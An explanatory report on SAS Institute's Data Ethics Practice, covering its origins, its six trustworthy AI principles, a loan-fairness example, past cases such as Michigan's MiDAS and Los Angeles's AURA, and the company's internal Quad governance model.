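# The SAS Data Ethics Practice and its trustworthy AI principles

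## Why SAS created a Data Ethics Practice

The SAS Data Ethics Practice is a unit of SAS Institute, an analytics software company in Cary, North Carolina. It coordinates how the company builds, buys and sells artificial intelligence (AI). Reggie Townsend has led the unit since SAS set it up in 2021. Companies call this kind of work AI governance, which covers the committees, rules, checks and training an organisation uses to decide how it may use AI and who is responsible for the results. Six principles guide the unit: human centricity, inclusivity, accountability, transparency, robustness, and privacy and security. Nearly all public information about why the unit exists comes from SAS or from interviews with its staff, mostly with Townsend.

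### SAS and Reggie Townsend

SAS, founded in 1976, makes software that organisations use to manage large sets of data and build models, which are calculations fitted to past records to make predictions about new cases. A bank might use a model to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent, and a hospital might use one to identify patients at risk. SAS's customers include some of the largest US banks and hospitals, according to Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023). Jack Thompson, who heads the company's US financial services business, said in GrepBeat's *The Download* (2023) that financial services account for about 44% of its worldwide revenue. Errors can harm people who never chose the software, such as an applicant who would have repaid but is refused a loan, or a sick patient who goes unnoticed. They can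 also affect some groups more than others. In SAS's *Who is responsible when AI is irresponsible* (2022), chief technology officer Bryan Harris explained that analytics uses the past to make decisions about the future, so if the old data is biased or leaves people out, the new decisions can be biased too. For example, if a lender used to turn down good applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a model fitted to its records may continue to rate those neighbourhoods as poor risks.

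Townsend came to the job from the part of SAS that sells and installs software. By late 2021 he had worked in technology for about two decades, including a little over six years at SAS. He began in professional services for life sciences customers, where he worked on deals and made sure the right technology and people were in place, and then moved into SAS's cloud business. According to his SAS staff profile, he studied engineering, business and leadership at Southern Illinois University, the Illinois Institute of Technology and the University of Chicago.

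### When the practice began

SAS established the Data Ethics Practice before May 2022, the start date some accounts give. In April 2022, SAS identified Townsend as the practice's director when announcing his seat on a national AI advisory committee, and on 5 May Harris wrote that SAS had established the practice. Townsend appears to give May 2022 as the start in a 2023 quotation in the telecoms magazine Mobile Europe, but the words "in May 2022" are in square brackets, meaning that an editor added them. The error may stem from SAS's launch of its "responsible innovation" initiative on 10 May 2022. The announcement featured the practice heavily, but as an existing team that would guide the initiative (SAS, 2022).

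The earliest firm evidence of the practice is SAS's *The Health Pulse S2E5*, an episode of a company podcast about health care. Host Greg Horne introduced Townsend as director of the "newly formed" practice. The podcast directory PodM8 lists the episode under 8 December 2021, which fits Townsend's statement that the company was 45 years old. He said his team was still testing the limits of its scope.

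The six principles were also in place by then. Townsend named all of them on the podcast and said his team was reviewing the entire product portfolio to see how each one showed up. BigDATAwire's *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI*, a report from the company's May 2023 conference, incorrectly placed their establishment a year before the event. SAS does not seem to have announced the unit's founding at the time, so the exact month is unknown, but the second half of 2021 is the best estimate.

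What May 2022 did add was a public programme. SAS uses "responsible innovation" for the application of its six principles from first idea through development to deployment. The company deliberately made the term wider than "responsible AI", on the grounds that an automated decision depends on data and business processes as well as on an algorithm. Harris listed four areas of work:

- policy, which meant helping customers understand and anticipate new rules on AI
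- process, meaning best practices for customers who want to use analytics for good
- product, or building ethical considerations into software that SAS can sell repeatedly
- people, the aim that SAS technology should help people and not harm them wherever it shows up.

Three of the four directly concern customers or products, so the practice had a role in the market as well as inside the company from its public launch.

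### The case for a separate unit

Horne asked Townsend on the podcast why SAS needed such a practice at all. His answer was conversational and somewhat scattered, but it amounts to an argument:

1. AI has failed in public, in hiring, lending, policing and criminal sentencing.
2. Good conduct by individual employees, together with obedience to the law, is important but does not prevent such failures.
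3. The market increasingly wants help with data ethics.
4. SAS therefore needs one consistent, coordinated approach to governing its AI.

Townsend described the practice as a precaution, a way to "get out in front" of trouble that others had already faced. He named no companies when he spoke of public failures, and he did not suggest that SAS had suffered one. He added that starting the practice did not mean the company had been unethical for 45 years.

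The case for the practice depends mostly on the claim that good conduct is not enough, because otherwise SAS could have relied on its existing lawyers and managers. Townsend's only direct support for this claim was his remark that AI "grows on itself". His definition of AI gives a better reason. He treats AI as a composite that runs from data collection through modelling to the decision somebody makes at the end. Different people handle each stage, and they can all behave properly and lawfully while a flaw passes from one stage to the next, because nobody is looking at the whole process.

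An example from Townsend's childhood shows how this can happen. He grew up in a Chicago neighbourhood with few grocery stores and plenty of fried food and liquor, and his grandmother travelled to a neighbouring town for better produce. People in such places have more hypertension and diabetes. A health data set could record those illnesses accurately, and an analyst could still conclude that African Americans are naturally prone to them, whereas Townsend attributes them to the food supply. Software built on the analyst's conclusion would give bad advice even though nobody had lied or broken a law. Townsend makes the general point in his *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend* (2023) to a US Senate forum, where he writes that "impact disregards intention". Catching such a mistake takes somebody who knows the history behind the data.

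The evidence for market demand is more mixed. Harris wrote in 2022 that customers across industries felt a growing responsibility to make automated decisions fair and explainable, and were looking to vendors such as SAS for help. Townsend later recalled some less enthusiastic responses. In StationLM's *Reggie Townsend* (2026), a transcript of the podcast *Scouting for Growth*, he described speaking to company directors when the practice was starting. One director, who had lived through waves of excitement over telecoms, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency, asked what made AI different. Both accounts can be true if the customers Harris met felt this responsibility before their boards did. Still, the "market need" of 2021 seems to have been partly a prediction of future demand.

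SAS announced in 2019 that it would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, and a public loss of confidence in AI would have hurt that investment. SecurityBrief's *SAS digs deeper into the core tenets of responsible AI* noted the planned spending in April 2021, some months before the practice appeared.

SAS's argument combines an ethical reason, the wish to spare people unfair treatment, with a commercial one, demand from customers. The public failures support both, because people were hurt and because, as Townsend said, companies were "legitimately getting in trouble". He has always been open about the commercial reasons. In BigDATAwire's *Meet Reggie Townsend, a 2023 Datanami Person to Watch* (2023), he said that companies have a legal incentive to stay ahead of regulation, and that ethical AI is good for profits because privacy breaches and discrimination cause financial and reputational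 damage. He told Axios that SAS wants to avoid hurting people wherever its software shows up. But when he then described the checks a business needs before it agrees to a customer's request, he listed only regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks to the company.

Regulation gave SAS another reason to create the practice, as well as a sales pitch. In its July 2022 brief *Data Ethics and Responsible Innovation*, SAS urged organisations to adopt principles before the rules arrived and pointed to activity in the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Uruguay. Townsend told Mobile Europe that his team had studied pending rules around the world so that customers who built on SAS could feel comfortable about complying. He also told the publication that trustworthy AI was a marketplace that SAS should approach "like a business".

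Moral and commercial reasons usually support the same action. A bank that discriminates against borrowers does wrong, and it may also pay a fine and embarrass its software supplier. The commercial reason weakens when nobody notices the harm. A person refused credit may never learn that a model played a part, and then nobody's reputation suffers. A reader commenting on Harris's post raised a similar problem, that designers cannot foresee every harm to vulnerable people, who may not recognise the harm themselves. Townsend partly answers this by asking his team to start with the most vulnerable people a technology might affect, at every stage from design to deployment. That instruction makes sense even if nobody would ever discover the harm, so it is hard to justify by commercial interest alone.

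### Data for Good and the 2023 merger

Horne also asked whether the new unit would take on Data for Good, SAS's programme of humanitarian and environmental data projects. "In some respects", Townsend replied, but he described the two as related but distinct sets of activities. Data for Good was philanthropic work within corporate social responsibility and relied on volunteers. The Data Ethics Practice was "baking this idea of ethics into our commercial interest", so that SAS would do the right thing partly because it was good for business.

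A unit that protects revenue has a stronger claim to funding and to influence over product decisions than a volunteer programme, which a company can cut in a lean year without changing anything it sells. That claim weakens when ethics and revenue conflict.

On 9 May 2023 SAS announced that it had made Data for Good part of the practice. SAS said the change would let it consider AI's potential to improve the world as well as its risks. Earlier Data for Good projects had dealt with rainforest destruction in Brazil and housing discrimination in New York City, and a new one would use AI and volunteers to help protect sea turtles in the Galápagos.

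The move complicates Townsend's distinction in both directions. Data for Good was less purely philanthropic than he had suggested, because its purposes, though respectable, serve the business. BigDATAwire reported that it came from the marketing department. Its main work was telling stories about data that benefits humanity, and Townsend said this would continue. It also runs an internal portal where employees can find projects that suit their skills, which he described as a way to retain staff.

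The practice also took on a publicity role. The same vice president was now responsible for both cautious advice about what SAS should build or sell and cheerful stories about what AI can do. Nothing public indicates that the stories have softened the advice, and there is a reasonable case for the merger because people who work on AI's harms may choose better projects. The team's themes for 2023 included AI's effects on vulnerable populations and its use in justice and public safety. However, SAS's later material on corporate responsibility groups the practice with philanthropy and Data for Good, a category from which Townsend had separated it in 2021.

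### From practice to wider organisation

Townsend rose in rank at about the same time, from director in a March 2023 Axios article to vice president in SAS's announcement of 9 May. SAS reported then that the practice had fulfilled more than 200 requests for advice from colleagues over the previous year. The figure indicates that employees knew where to take questions, although SAS did not say how often the advice changed a decision. Ingeniøren's *Philip Jones*, a speaker biography from the Biden years that appears under a colleague's name, divides the unit's work into advisory services and enablement, product strategy, and thought leadership.

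A larger change came in 2026. Townsend was still listed as vice president of the Data Ethics Practice in the February issue of AI Magazine (2026) and on his SAS author page in March. By June, his author page listed him as Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact, leading a global organisation of the same name, though SAS's responsible innovation page still had his old title in July. The original unit, now called the Data & AI Ethics Practice, is one of the organisation's five parts. The others are AI & Society initiatives, AI Governance Advisory, the Standards, Regulations & Risk Intelligence programmes, and Accessible & Adaptive AI. Data for Good, an older programme, would seem to fit under AI & Society, but Townsend's profile does not mention it.

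Townsend explained part of the new structure on *Scouting for Growth* that month. Compliance reports to him, but he disliked the word because nobody welcomes a visit from the compliance person. He therefore recast the team around standards, regulations and "risk intelligence", meaning warning colleagues about weak points early enough for them to act. His thinking is similar to that of 2021, when he wanted SAS to get ahead of other companies' mistakes, but he now applies it to colleagues who see governance as another chore.

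SAS does not appear to have publicly announced the reorganisation or published staff numbers for the practice or the organisation around it. Without a headcount, it is hard to judge how much influence the practice can have in a company whose research and development division alone has nearly 4,000 people.

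## What the six principles mean

The official wording of the six principles is very short. SAS's *Responsible Innovation*, a page on the company's website, gives each one a single line. In slightly plainer words, the lines are:

- Human centricity: support people's well-being, their agency and "equity".
- Inclusivity: make technology accessible and involve people with varied views and backgrounds.
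- Accountability: "proactively" find harmful effects and reduce them.
- Transparency: be open about what a system is for, what its risks are and how it reaches decisions.
- Robustness: work dependably and safely, and manage possible risks for as long as a system exists.
- Privacy and security: safeguard the ways in which anyone uses a person's data.

Members of the Data Ethics Practice and other SAS employees have explained the principles at greater length, mostly in blog posts. These explanations often go further than the official wording, but blog posts are less binding on the company. The example of a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan helps show what each principle would require in practice.

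### Human centricity and inclusivity

SAS puts human centricity first. Its *A Comprehensive Approach to Trustworthy AI Governance* defines trustworthy AI as a system built with human centricity in mind and with "appropriate levels" of the other qualities. SAS's wording varies slightly from page to page, and the list here includes "completeness" but omits privacy and security. In SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), Townsend said the company uses this principle to make difficult decisions, such as whether to sell to a certain kind of customer for a certain purpose.

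The official description of human centricity has three parts: well-being, agency and equity. SAS's *AI Ethics Part 2* (2023), an employee's guide, likens the principle to the doctor's rule of doing no harm and adds that AI should improve equity and not make inequities worse. In SAS's *3 attributes of human centricity in trustworthy AI development* (2023), Vrushali Sawant, a data scientist in the practice, defines agency as people's ability to keep control over AI systems that affect their lives. Her main method is to have a person carry out or approve certain steps, which is known as having a human in the loop. At the bank, a loan officer would review the model's refusals and could overturn them.

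That method does not quite meet the definition, because it gives control to the loan officer rather than to the people whose lives the system affects. For the applicant, Sawant offers data literacy, meaning enough understanding of data to see how an organisation reached a decision and to hold it to account. This might help an applicant write a good complaint, but only if the bank accepts complaints.

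SAS's official description of inclusivity covers accessible software and a range of people involved in making it. Sawant's post, SAS (2023), adds data that represents everyone the model will be used to assess. SAS's accessibility team tests its software during design, and several members use screen readers, which read a display aloud, in their daily lives. The bank would need an application form that blind customers can use, records from people of all backgrounds and income levels, and a varied team to define the problem before anyone builds a model.

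Human centricity and inclusivity overlap, and Sawant recommends comparing a model's performance across groups for both. Broadly, inclusivity concerns who uses the system, who designs it and who is represented in its data, while human centricity concerns how the system affects people. A bank could satisfy inclusivity but fail human centricity if a diverse team built an accessible model on representative data and the bank used it to steer people into loans they cannot afford.

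### Accountability and transparency

In ordinary English, someone who is accountable has to answer for what happened. SAS's official description of the principle covers only finding and reducing harm. SAS's *Accountability in AI* (2023), to which Sawant and her colleague Kristi Boyd contributed, comes closer to the ordinary meaning. It recommends that an organisation name an owner for each step of a decision, keep a record of who took part, give customers a way to report errors, and offer remedies to people affected by a system's unexpected behaviour.

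They also describe accountability as shared by everyone who deals with a system. In 2022, Harris had put more of the responsibility on builders, writing for SAS that anyone who develops technology to automate decisions for others should be responsible for the outcomes. Shared responsibility is realistic, because the software company, the bank and the loan officer each control a different part of the process. But it also allows each of them to blame the others, so the named owner matters a great deal. At the bank, this would be a particular manager who would have to correct a mistaken refusal.

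Transparency requires clear communication about what a model is for, what it cannot do and how it reaches its results. In *Embedding responsible innovation*, an article on the Dutch trade site BI Platform, Sawant recommends recording where data came from and where it goes (data lineage) and using techniques for interpreting a model's results. One common technique, Shapley values, divides a score among the inputs, so a lender can see how much an applicant's debts lowered the score. The employee's guide from SAS mentions loan refusals and notes that the law sometimes requires explanations in finance.

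Transparency lets people see how a decision was made, whereas accountability obliges somebody to correct it if it is wrong. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that the model counted an old debt against her, then do nothing when she proves that the debt was never hers. It could also correct its errors without explaining any of them. SAS's official description of transparency does not specify who should receive the explanation, so a bank might argue that it had complied by explaining the model only to its own managers and regulators.

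### Robustness, and privacy and security

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. In the article for BI Platform, Sawant contrasts this with a system whose output depends on the day and the phase of the moon. She advises testing a model against a range of inputs and real situations, and monitoring it after launch for accuracy, fairness and relevance. The usual danger is drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the model's training data. In *Why Robustness is Key to Deploying AI*, a SAS employee who posts as CatTruxillo asked students on a free SAS course how a changing environment affects predictions. A colleague replied that fast change can leave a model "completely maladapted". For example, a loan model fitted to years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once their payments rise.

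Privacy protects the people the data describes, and security keeps out anyone who has no right to the data. The bank would have to identify the fields that could reveal who someone is, hide or mask them where possible, and restrict access to the rest. Sawant bases the principle on respect for people's right to decide about their own privacy. The employee's guide extends the principle to the intellectual property of SAS's customers, whose interests differ from those of the people in the data and can conflict with them. For example, a bank may want to keep its scoring method secret from an applicant who wants to know why it refused her.

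Robustness deals mainly with unintended failures, such as drift, and security with intruders and leaks. Either can fail without the other, as when a model stays accurate for years while criminals copy its records. Privacy can conflict with inclusivity, because a bank cannot compare how its model treats ethnic groups unless it holds or estimates applicants' ethnicity.

### Starting with the most vulnerable

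Townsend gave SiliconANGLE two banking examples of his rule of starting with the most vulnerable people. When a bank makes loan decisions, or declines somebody credit because it suspects fraud, he asks who is potentially the most vulnerable.

Townsend's rule changes which mistakes a team addresses first. Suppose a fraud model wrongly blocks two customers' cards. One customer has savings and two other cards, so the mistake is a nuisance. The other needs the card to buy food that evening. Both mistakes count equally in an overall accuracy figure, but a team that follows the rule would begin with the second customer and might have a person check such cases quickly.

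In a post for SAS, Sawant turns the human centricity principle into two questions, "For what purpose?" and "For whom might this fail?", and argues that protecting the most vulnerable benefits society as a whole. In CIO&Leader's *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*, Townsend adds a third, "To what end?", by which he means how far an organisation is willing to go and what it would count as success. If the answers reveal harm, he says, leaders need to rethink the project or reduce the harm.

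SAS can apply the rule to its own choices about what to build and whom to sell to. It has less power over how customers use the software, since a bank can keep its model unchanged despite SAS's advice. Townsend acknowledges that customers often make the final decision about loans and fraud, and he describes SAS's obligation as helping to counsel them.

### Bias and intended use

Townsend does not think anyone can remove all bias from AI. "Bias exists because humans exist," he told CIO&Leader, adding that technologists should not try to eliminate it. Their job is to flag biases that could do harm in the model's intended use, so that the organisation can choose how to respond. He also argued that some bias is good. For example, medical treatments should account for the different biological needs of women and men.

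The medical example is easy to accept because it is hardly what people mean when they complain about biased AI. A treatment that allows for women's biology uses a relevant difference to serve them better. Critics of loan models object to models that rely on irrelevant differences or make more mistakes about some groups than others. Calling both "bias" makes the problems with loan models sound more acceptable than they are.

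Townsend's point about intended use is stronger. A pattern that hardly matters in one setting can do serious damage in another, so he rejects a single schedule of checks for everyone. He said lenders may need to check their loan models routinely and health care providers should check more often, while a construction company might not need to. But the use matters more than the industry, since a construction company may also use a model to choose whom to hire.

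### An invented loan example

Even when everyone knows the intended use, the principles may not determine what is fair. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 800 in Group A and 600 in Group B would repay. The bank could use a perfectly accurate model, or approve equal numbers from each group, choosing the people most likely to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
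| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Perfectly accurate model: approved | 800 | 600 |
| Equal approvals: approved | 700 | 700 |
| Equal approvals: refused, but would have repaid | 100 | 0 |
| Equal approvals: accepted, but will not repay | 0 | 100 |

The bank makes 1,400 loans either way. The accurate model correctly predicts whether each person will repay, but it approves 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B. Equal approval rates remove that gap but lead to 200 mistakes, because the bank refuses 100 people in Group A who would have repaid and lends to 100 in Group B who will not.

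SAS's official line uses the word "equity", which does not settle which result is right. It could mean treating individuals alike when they are equally likely to repay, which favours the accurate model. It could also mean equal access to credit, especially if past discrimination explains why fewer people in Group B can repay. But a loan that somebody cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

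Sawant's inclusivity post for SAS gives two tests that can conflict. The first is that a model should have the same probability of predicting a default regardless of race, gender or ethnicity. Read literally, this requires equal approvals, and the perfect model fails because it predicts default for 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B. The second test is whether a model performs differently for different groups, and the perfect model passes because it makes no mistakes for either group. A developer who followed the post would still have to decide which test mattered more.

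Townsend's rule does not settle the matter either, because it is unclear who the most vulnerable people are. They might be the people in Group B whom the accurate model rejects, since they may have nowhere else to borrow. They might equally be the 100 people who get loans from the bank and then default.

### Comparison with the OECD principles

The best-known international list comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers last revised in May 2024, is not legally binding. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

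Most of SAS's principles have a counterpart in the OECD's. Both sets support human well-being and agency, open communication about AI systems, reliable operation throughout a system's life, and the protection of personal data. SAS gives accessibility and diverse perspectives their own principle, while the OECD includes diversity and the inclusion of underrepresented people within broader principles. The OECD also covers subjects that SAS's official wording does not mention, such as labour rights, misinformation and the environment.

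SAS has no separate principle of fairness. The closest is "equity", one of three aims under human centricity, which SAS's one-line definitions do not explain. The OECD puts fairness in the heading of a principle and lists non-discrimination and equality beside it. The OECD's wording makes it clearer what organisations must avoid, but it would not settle the choice between the two loan models either.

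The other important difference is in what the principles offer people who think a system has treated them wrongly. Under the OECD's transparency principle, organisations should give people adversely affected by an AI system the information they need to challenge its output. None of SAS's one-line definitions includes a means of challenge or redress. The staff post on accountability does mention customer feedback and remedies, but the official definition covers only identifying and mitigating harm. The OECD principle is also limited, since it covers information for a challenge but not a right to win one or to receive compensation.

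Townsend told BigDATAwire in 2023 that much of SAS's wording is "common language" that other organisations also use. He said that what matters is how the principles "get actuated", or put into effect, and that this depends on culture. He is right that original wording would not protect anybody, and a company could do more for people than its principles require. But outsiders can read the wording more easily than they can observe the culture. If SAS expects its customers to let people challenge decisions, it could easily add that to the official wording.

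### Michigan's unemployment system

SAS worked for governments long before it had a Data Ethics Practice, and two earlier projects show what accountability might have required. The better documented one involved MiDAS, a system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and could decide, with no human involved, that a claimant had committed fraud. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of an appeal ruling, failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. The state could then take people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

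The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor found that the practice had broken federal regulations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. A department official had told the agency that fraud findings needed a full investigation and that an automated system could not make them, so the regulations required what SAS calls a human in the loop.

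Five claimants sued in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. In 2020, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that SAS did not design, implement or operate MiDAS, but supplied separate fraud-detection software. The agency decided which patterns were suspicious, SAS configured the software to find them, and the agency used the alerts to help choose what to investigate. The software went live on 11 June 2015, after the agency had issued its fraud findings against all five plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had already abandoned their claim against SAS, and Lawson dismissed it because they could not trace their injuries to the company. The dismissal was "without prejudice", meaning that it did not finally decide the merits.

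The agency's supervisors won their part of the case on appeal in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. In a separate state lawsuit against the agency, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people whom MiDAS had falsely accused, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

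Lawson's order clears SAS of responsibility for what happened to the five plaintiffs. It leaves open a smaller question about other claimants, because he also wrote that the agency used data from SAS's software in MiDAS's fraud decisions for roughly two months in 2015. MiDAS had been running for 20 months when the software went live. A supplier committed to "proactively" identifying harm would have asked what happened to people after an alert, and whether anyone checked the result. The order does not discuss whether SAS asked, which did not matter to the legal issue. In a later blog post about ethical AI, SAS cited MiDAS as a system that wrongly flagged thousands of residents' accounts.

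### The Los Angeles child-welfare tool

The public radio outlet LAist reported that Los Angeles County's child-welfare department hired SAS statisticians to develop a tool called Project AURA. The tool scored children already in contact with the department on the likelihood of a tragic outcome. The pilot ended in October 2014. According to a column in WitnessLA, SAS tested the tool on past reports, and the county never used it on actual cases.

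A retired judge, Nash (2017), reported the results to the county's supervisors in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety*. AURA correctly detected 171 children at the highest risk of abuse, but it also gave high scores to 3,829 who were not at risk of a bad outcome, so only about one flag in 23 was right. Nash warned that so many false alarms could overwhelm the department. He also criticised AURA as a "black box", because SAS owned the method and outsiders could not see how different factors affected a score. The county dropped the project.

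A columnist in The Chronicle of Social Change drew a more favourable conclusion, arguing that AURA's results showed how powerful such tools could be. The disagreement depends partly on intended use, as Townsend's view of bias would suggest. A false alarm may do a family little harm if a high score leads to an offer of help, but thousands of families could face unfounded suspicion if it leads to an investigation. Both the child in danger and the wrongly suspected family are vulnerable, so starting with the most vulnerable would not by itself determine how many false alarms to accept.

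SAS's transparency principle did not yet exist, but it would have applied directly to the complaint that AURA was a black box. Secrecy was not the only reason AURA was dropped, however, since Nash made the same complaint about the county's existing risk-assessment tool and still recommended keeping it, partly because studies supported its accuracy. He also set out standards for any future predictive tool, including a clear purpose, an open design and independent evaluation of the results. SAS's official wording of its principles covers purpose and, at least in part, openness, but does not provide for anyone outside the organisation to check the results.

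## How SAS applies the principles internally

SAS applies the six principles to its own work through a governance model it calls the Quad, whose four parts are now oversight, operations, compliance and culture. SAS intends the model to help it foresee and avoid unintentional harm, "particularly for the most vulnerable", which matches Townsend's rule about where to start. The company explains fairly clearly what each part is for, but says much less about the decisions that result.

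### The four parts of the Quad

| Part | Name in 2023 and 2024 | Who takes part | What they do | When they act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversight | Executives from across SAS | Advise leaders on AI in sales, consulting, product development and procurement | At regular meetings |
| Operations | Platform | Product managers and engineers, with the Data Ethics Practice | Turn demand into AI products | During development |
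| Compliance | Controls | Working groups from many divisions | Monitor, audit and identify problems to fix | Before public release |
| Culture | Culture | All staff, including "ambassadors" for AI ethics | Share knowledge and encourage good habits | Continuously |

SAS says the AI that operations develops should have a market, fit with the company's other products, comply with regulation and follow the ethics principles. It does not say which condition takes priority when they conflict. Suppose developers propose software that ranks job applicants, and it is lawful and likely to sell but works poorly for people with career gaps. Operations staff could redesign it, compliance staff could flag the problem before release, and the oversight executives could advise against selling it. But each group might assume that another would deal with the problem.

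Prathiba Krishna of SAS still used the names "platform" and "controls" in AI Magazine in July 2024. SAS had adopted the new names by its May 2025 conference, which ITPro covered in *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*. SAS described the official duties in identical words under the old names, so the change did not alter them.

Townsend's explanation of operations has broadened, though. In Mobile Europe's *The importance of ethics in the use of AI*, a May 2023 interview, he called platform the technology component and stressed that the other three-quarters of the Quad was not about technology. Three years later he told CIO&Leader that operations means rethinking how a business works before adding AI to it. For example, SAS had just overhauled its financial system at great expense, so it had to consider how, or whether, to use AI there. "Operations" is a better name for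 that job, although the official description of the duty still covers only developing technology.

### The AI Oversight Committee

A formal body, the AI Oversight Committee, handles oversight. SAS gave the fullest account of it in a 2024 statement on the European Union's AI Act, a law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The committee includes executives from all company divisions and reports to the Executive Leadership Team. The vice president of the Data Ethics Practice, then Townsend, chairs it. In a later account of its approach to the Act, SAS described the members as experienced staff from various departments and regions, which could include people below executive rank. Neither account names the other members.

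The committee reviews AI projects, assesses the company's efforts to comply with the law and recommends improvements. It also steers the compliance programme for AI regulations, which involves hundreds of employees in a core working group and several smaller groups. SAS's lawyers, the committee and the leadership team contributed to a policy on how employees may use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

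Townsend also gives the committee a financial job. Departments bring it their proposed uses of AI, and the members look for overlaps. If marketing has already built something that finance could use, SAS avoids paying another supplier. This gives executives a reason to take part even if ethics is not their main concern.

SAS says the committee advises, recommends and guides, and that it has influenced important decisions, but does not say the committee can stop a sale or a release. The committee's advice can still matter, because the executives who give it may run the divisions that would act on it. SAS has described no rule for cases where the committee objects to a lucrative deal and the leadership team wants to go ahead.

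### Checks before release

Compliance staff are supposed to find problems before a product or service becomes public. In 2023 Townsend told Mobile Europe that this part of the Quad handled risk management, auditing and performance management. His team was also combining the main elements of pending laws into one approach to risk, so SAS would not need a separate method for each country.

Of its internal checks, SAS best explains its review for practices prohibited by the AI Act, such as using AI to deliberately manipulate people. A working group from different functions and countries reviewed the company's products and practices. It concluded that SAS did not engage in any prohibited practice and that no planned project was at risk of doing so. According to SAS, the group based this conclusion on feedback from participants who made broad inquiries in their own departments. SAS has also added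 a standard step to product development that screens new offerings for prohibited uses.

Asking departments is a sensible way to find a product that its makers know is manipulative, but it is less likely to uncover a problem that a department has failed to recognise or would rather not report. SAS mentions no outside reviewer. The result is also modest, because a loan model that treats applicants unfairly could breach several of SAS's principles without being a prohibited practice.

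Townsend oversees both the unit that advises on AI products and the staff who check compliance. A senior manager who cares about ethics can help get compliance staff's concerns heard. But SAS describes this part of the Quad as providing "checks and balances", which are usually stronger when the checkers and advisers have different bosses.

Townsend would probably say that no single team should be solely responsible for applying the principles. On the 2026 podcast that StationLM transcribed, he argued that employees should consider rules while they design a process or product, because a compliance officer who comes in at the end only adds to their work. This could prevent expensive late changes, but when responsibility is shared, each person may assume someone else is handling it.

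### What SAS sells and buys

Townsend told SiliconANGLE in 2025 that his oversight work covers "everything from what we buy to what we sell" in AI. SAS considers the customer, the purpose and the part of the world involved, because reviewing the software alone would not show whether it will do good or harm. A program that finds unusual payments, for example, could help a bank catch thieves or help a government trace donations to its opponents.

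Townsend gave no example of a deal that SAS refused or changed, and the company's accounts of its oversight work don't include one either. Confidentiality may explain part of this, because a software company has little reason to name a customer it turned away. SAS could still publish a yearly count of such deals or describe one without naming the customer.

SAS's public acceptable use policy, which applies to customers after a sale, forbids them to use its products to break AI laws, discriminate unlawfully or deprive anyone of due process. The Michigan lawsuit concerned this last kind of harm. For riskier uses, including financial services, employment, health care and law enforcement, customers must weigh the risks and benefits, test the system adequately and provide meaningful human oversight, even where the law does not require it. SAS may block a customer's access or end the contract,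 normally after giving notice.

This power is stronger than any that SAS describes for the oversight committee, but it depends on SAS finding out about misuse, and the policy includes no system of inspections. The policy's ban on using SAS products where a malfunction could cause serious injury or death is also hard to take literally, because SAS allows health care uses under certain conditions, and a faulty hospital model could fail to identify a dying patient.

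The policy makes customers solely responsible for the effects of models they build with SAS software. That is ordinary legal protection for a supplier, but it is much narrower than the accountability principle.

SAS reviews generative AI tools before adopting them to check that they fit its policies and its obligations to customers. When it uses another company's model in its own products, it confirms that the supplier protects confidential data and does not train models on what customers type. These checks are useful for privacy, but SAS says less about how it would judge a supplier on inclusivity or human centricity, which are less likely to be covered in a contract.

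### Requests for advice and staff training

By May 2023, the Data Ethics Practice had fulfilled more than 200 requests for advice, an average of about four a week, which is a substantial workload for a new unit. SAS described them only as questions about responsible innovation from around the company and did not break the total down by subject. A request could have been anything from a quick question about wording to a dispute over a large contract.

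The responsible innovation section of *Social Impact & Responsibility*, a SAS report covering 2023, does not give a later count. Townsend mentioned "40 different use cases" a month at the 2025 conference, but he was extrapolating from two requests he had received on one day, so the figure does not update the earlier total.

The practice also began training staff to handle some questions themselves. Townsend told BigDATAwire in 2023 that the training starts with the principles and then puts employees in situations where the right answer is unclear. They might have to decide what to disclose about a product's capabilities during a sales conversation or consulting project, and explain their reasons for and against. He wanted people to recognise an ethical risk as close to the transaction as possible.

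A saleswoman might know that a fraud model makes more mistakes about people with short credit histories. If the bank has not asked about them, mentioning the problem might lose her the sale. A definition of transparency will not help her much in deciding what to do, though practice with a similar case might. But Townsend said the training contained little explicit instruction beyond the definitions, so two employees could take the same course and still make opposite choices. Discussion also does not change the incentives of someone whose pay depends on closing the deal.

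SAS has since added several more formal kinds of training:

- AI literacy is part of the compliance training for the whole company.
- Users of certain generative AI tools must take a course on the specific tool.
- Employees who deal with customers have a continuing series on responsible innovation.
- The AI Ethics Ambassadors programme promotes good practice among colleagues.

In 2024, SAS described its employee training as "obligatory and tailored". Neither that statement nor the later list of courses includes completion rates, test results or the number of ambassadors.

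### The 2026 plays

The newest measure is a set of plays, which are guides to using AI responsibly in a particular job. Townsend told CIO&Leader in 2026 that SAS had started with "a couple of core" plays. They cover how staff might use AI to help develop software, generate marketing content, or do finance or human resources work such as recruitment.

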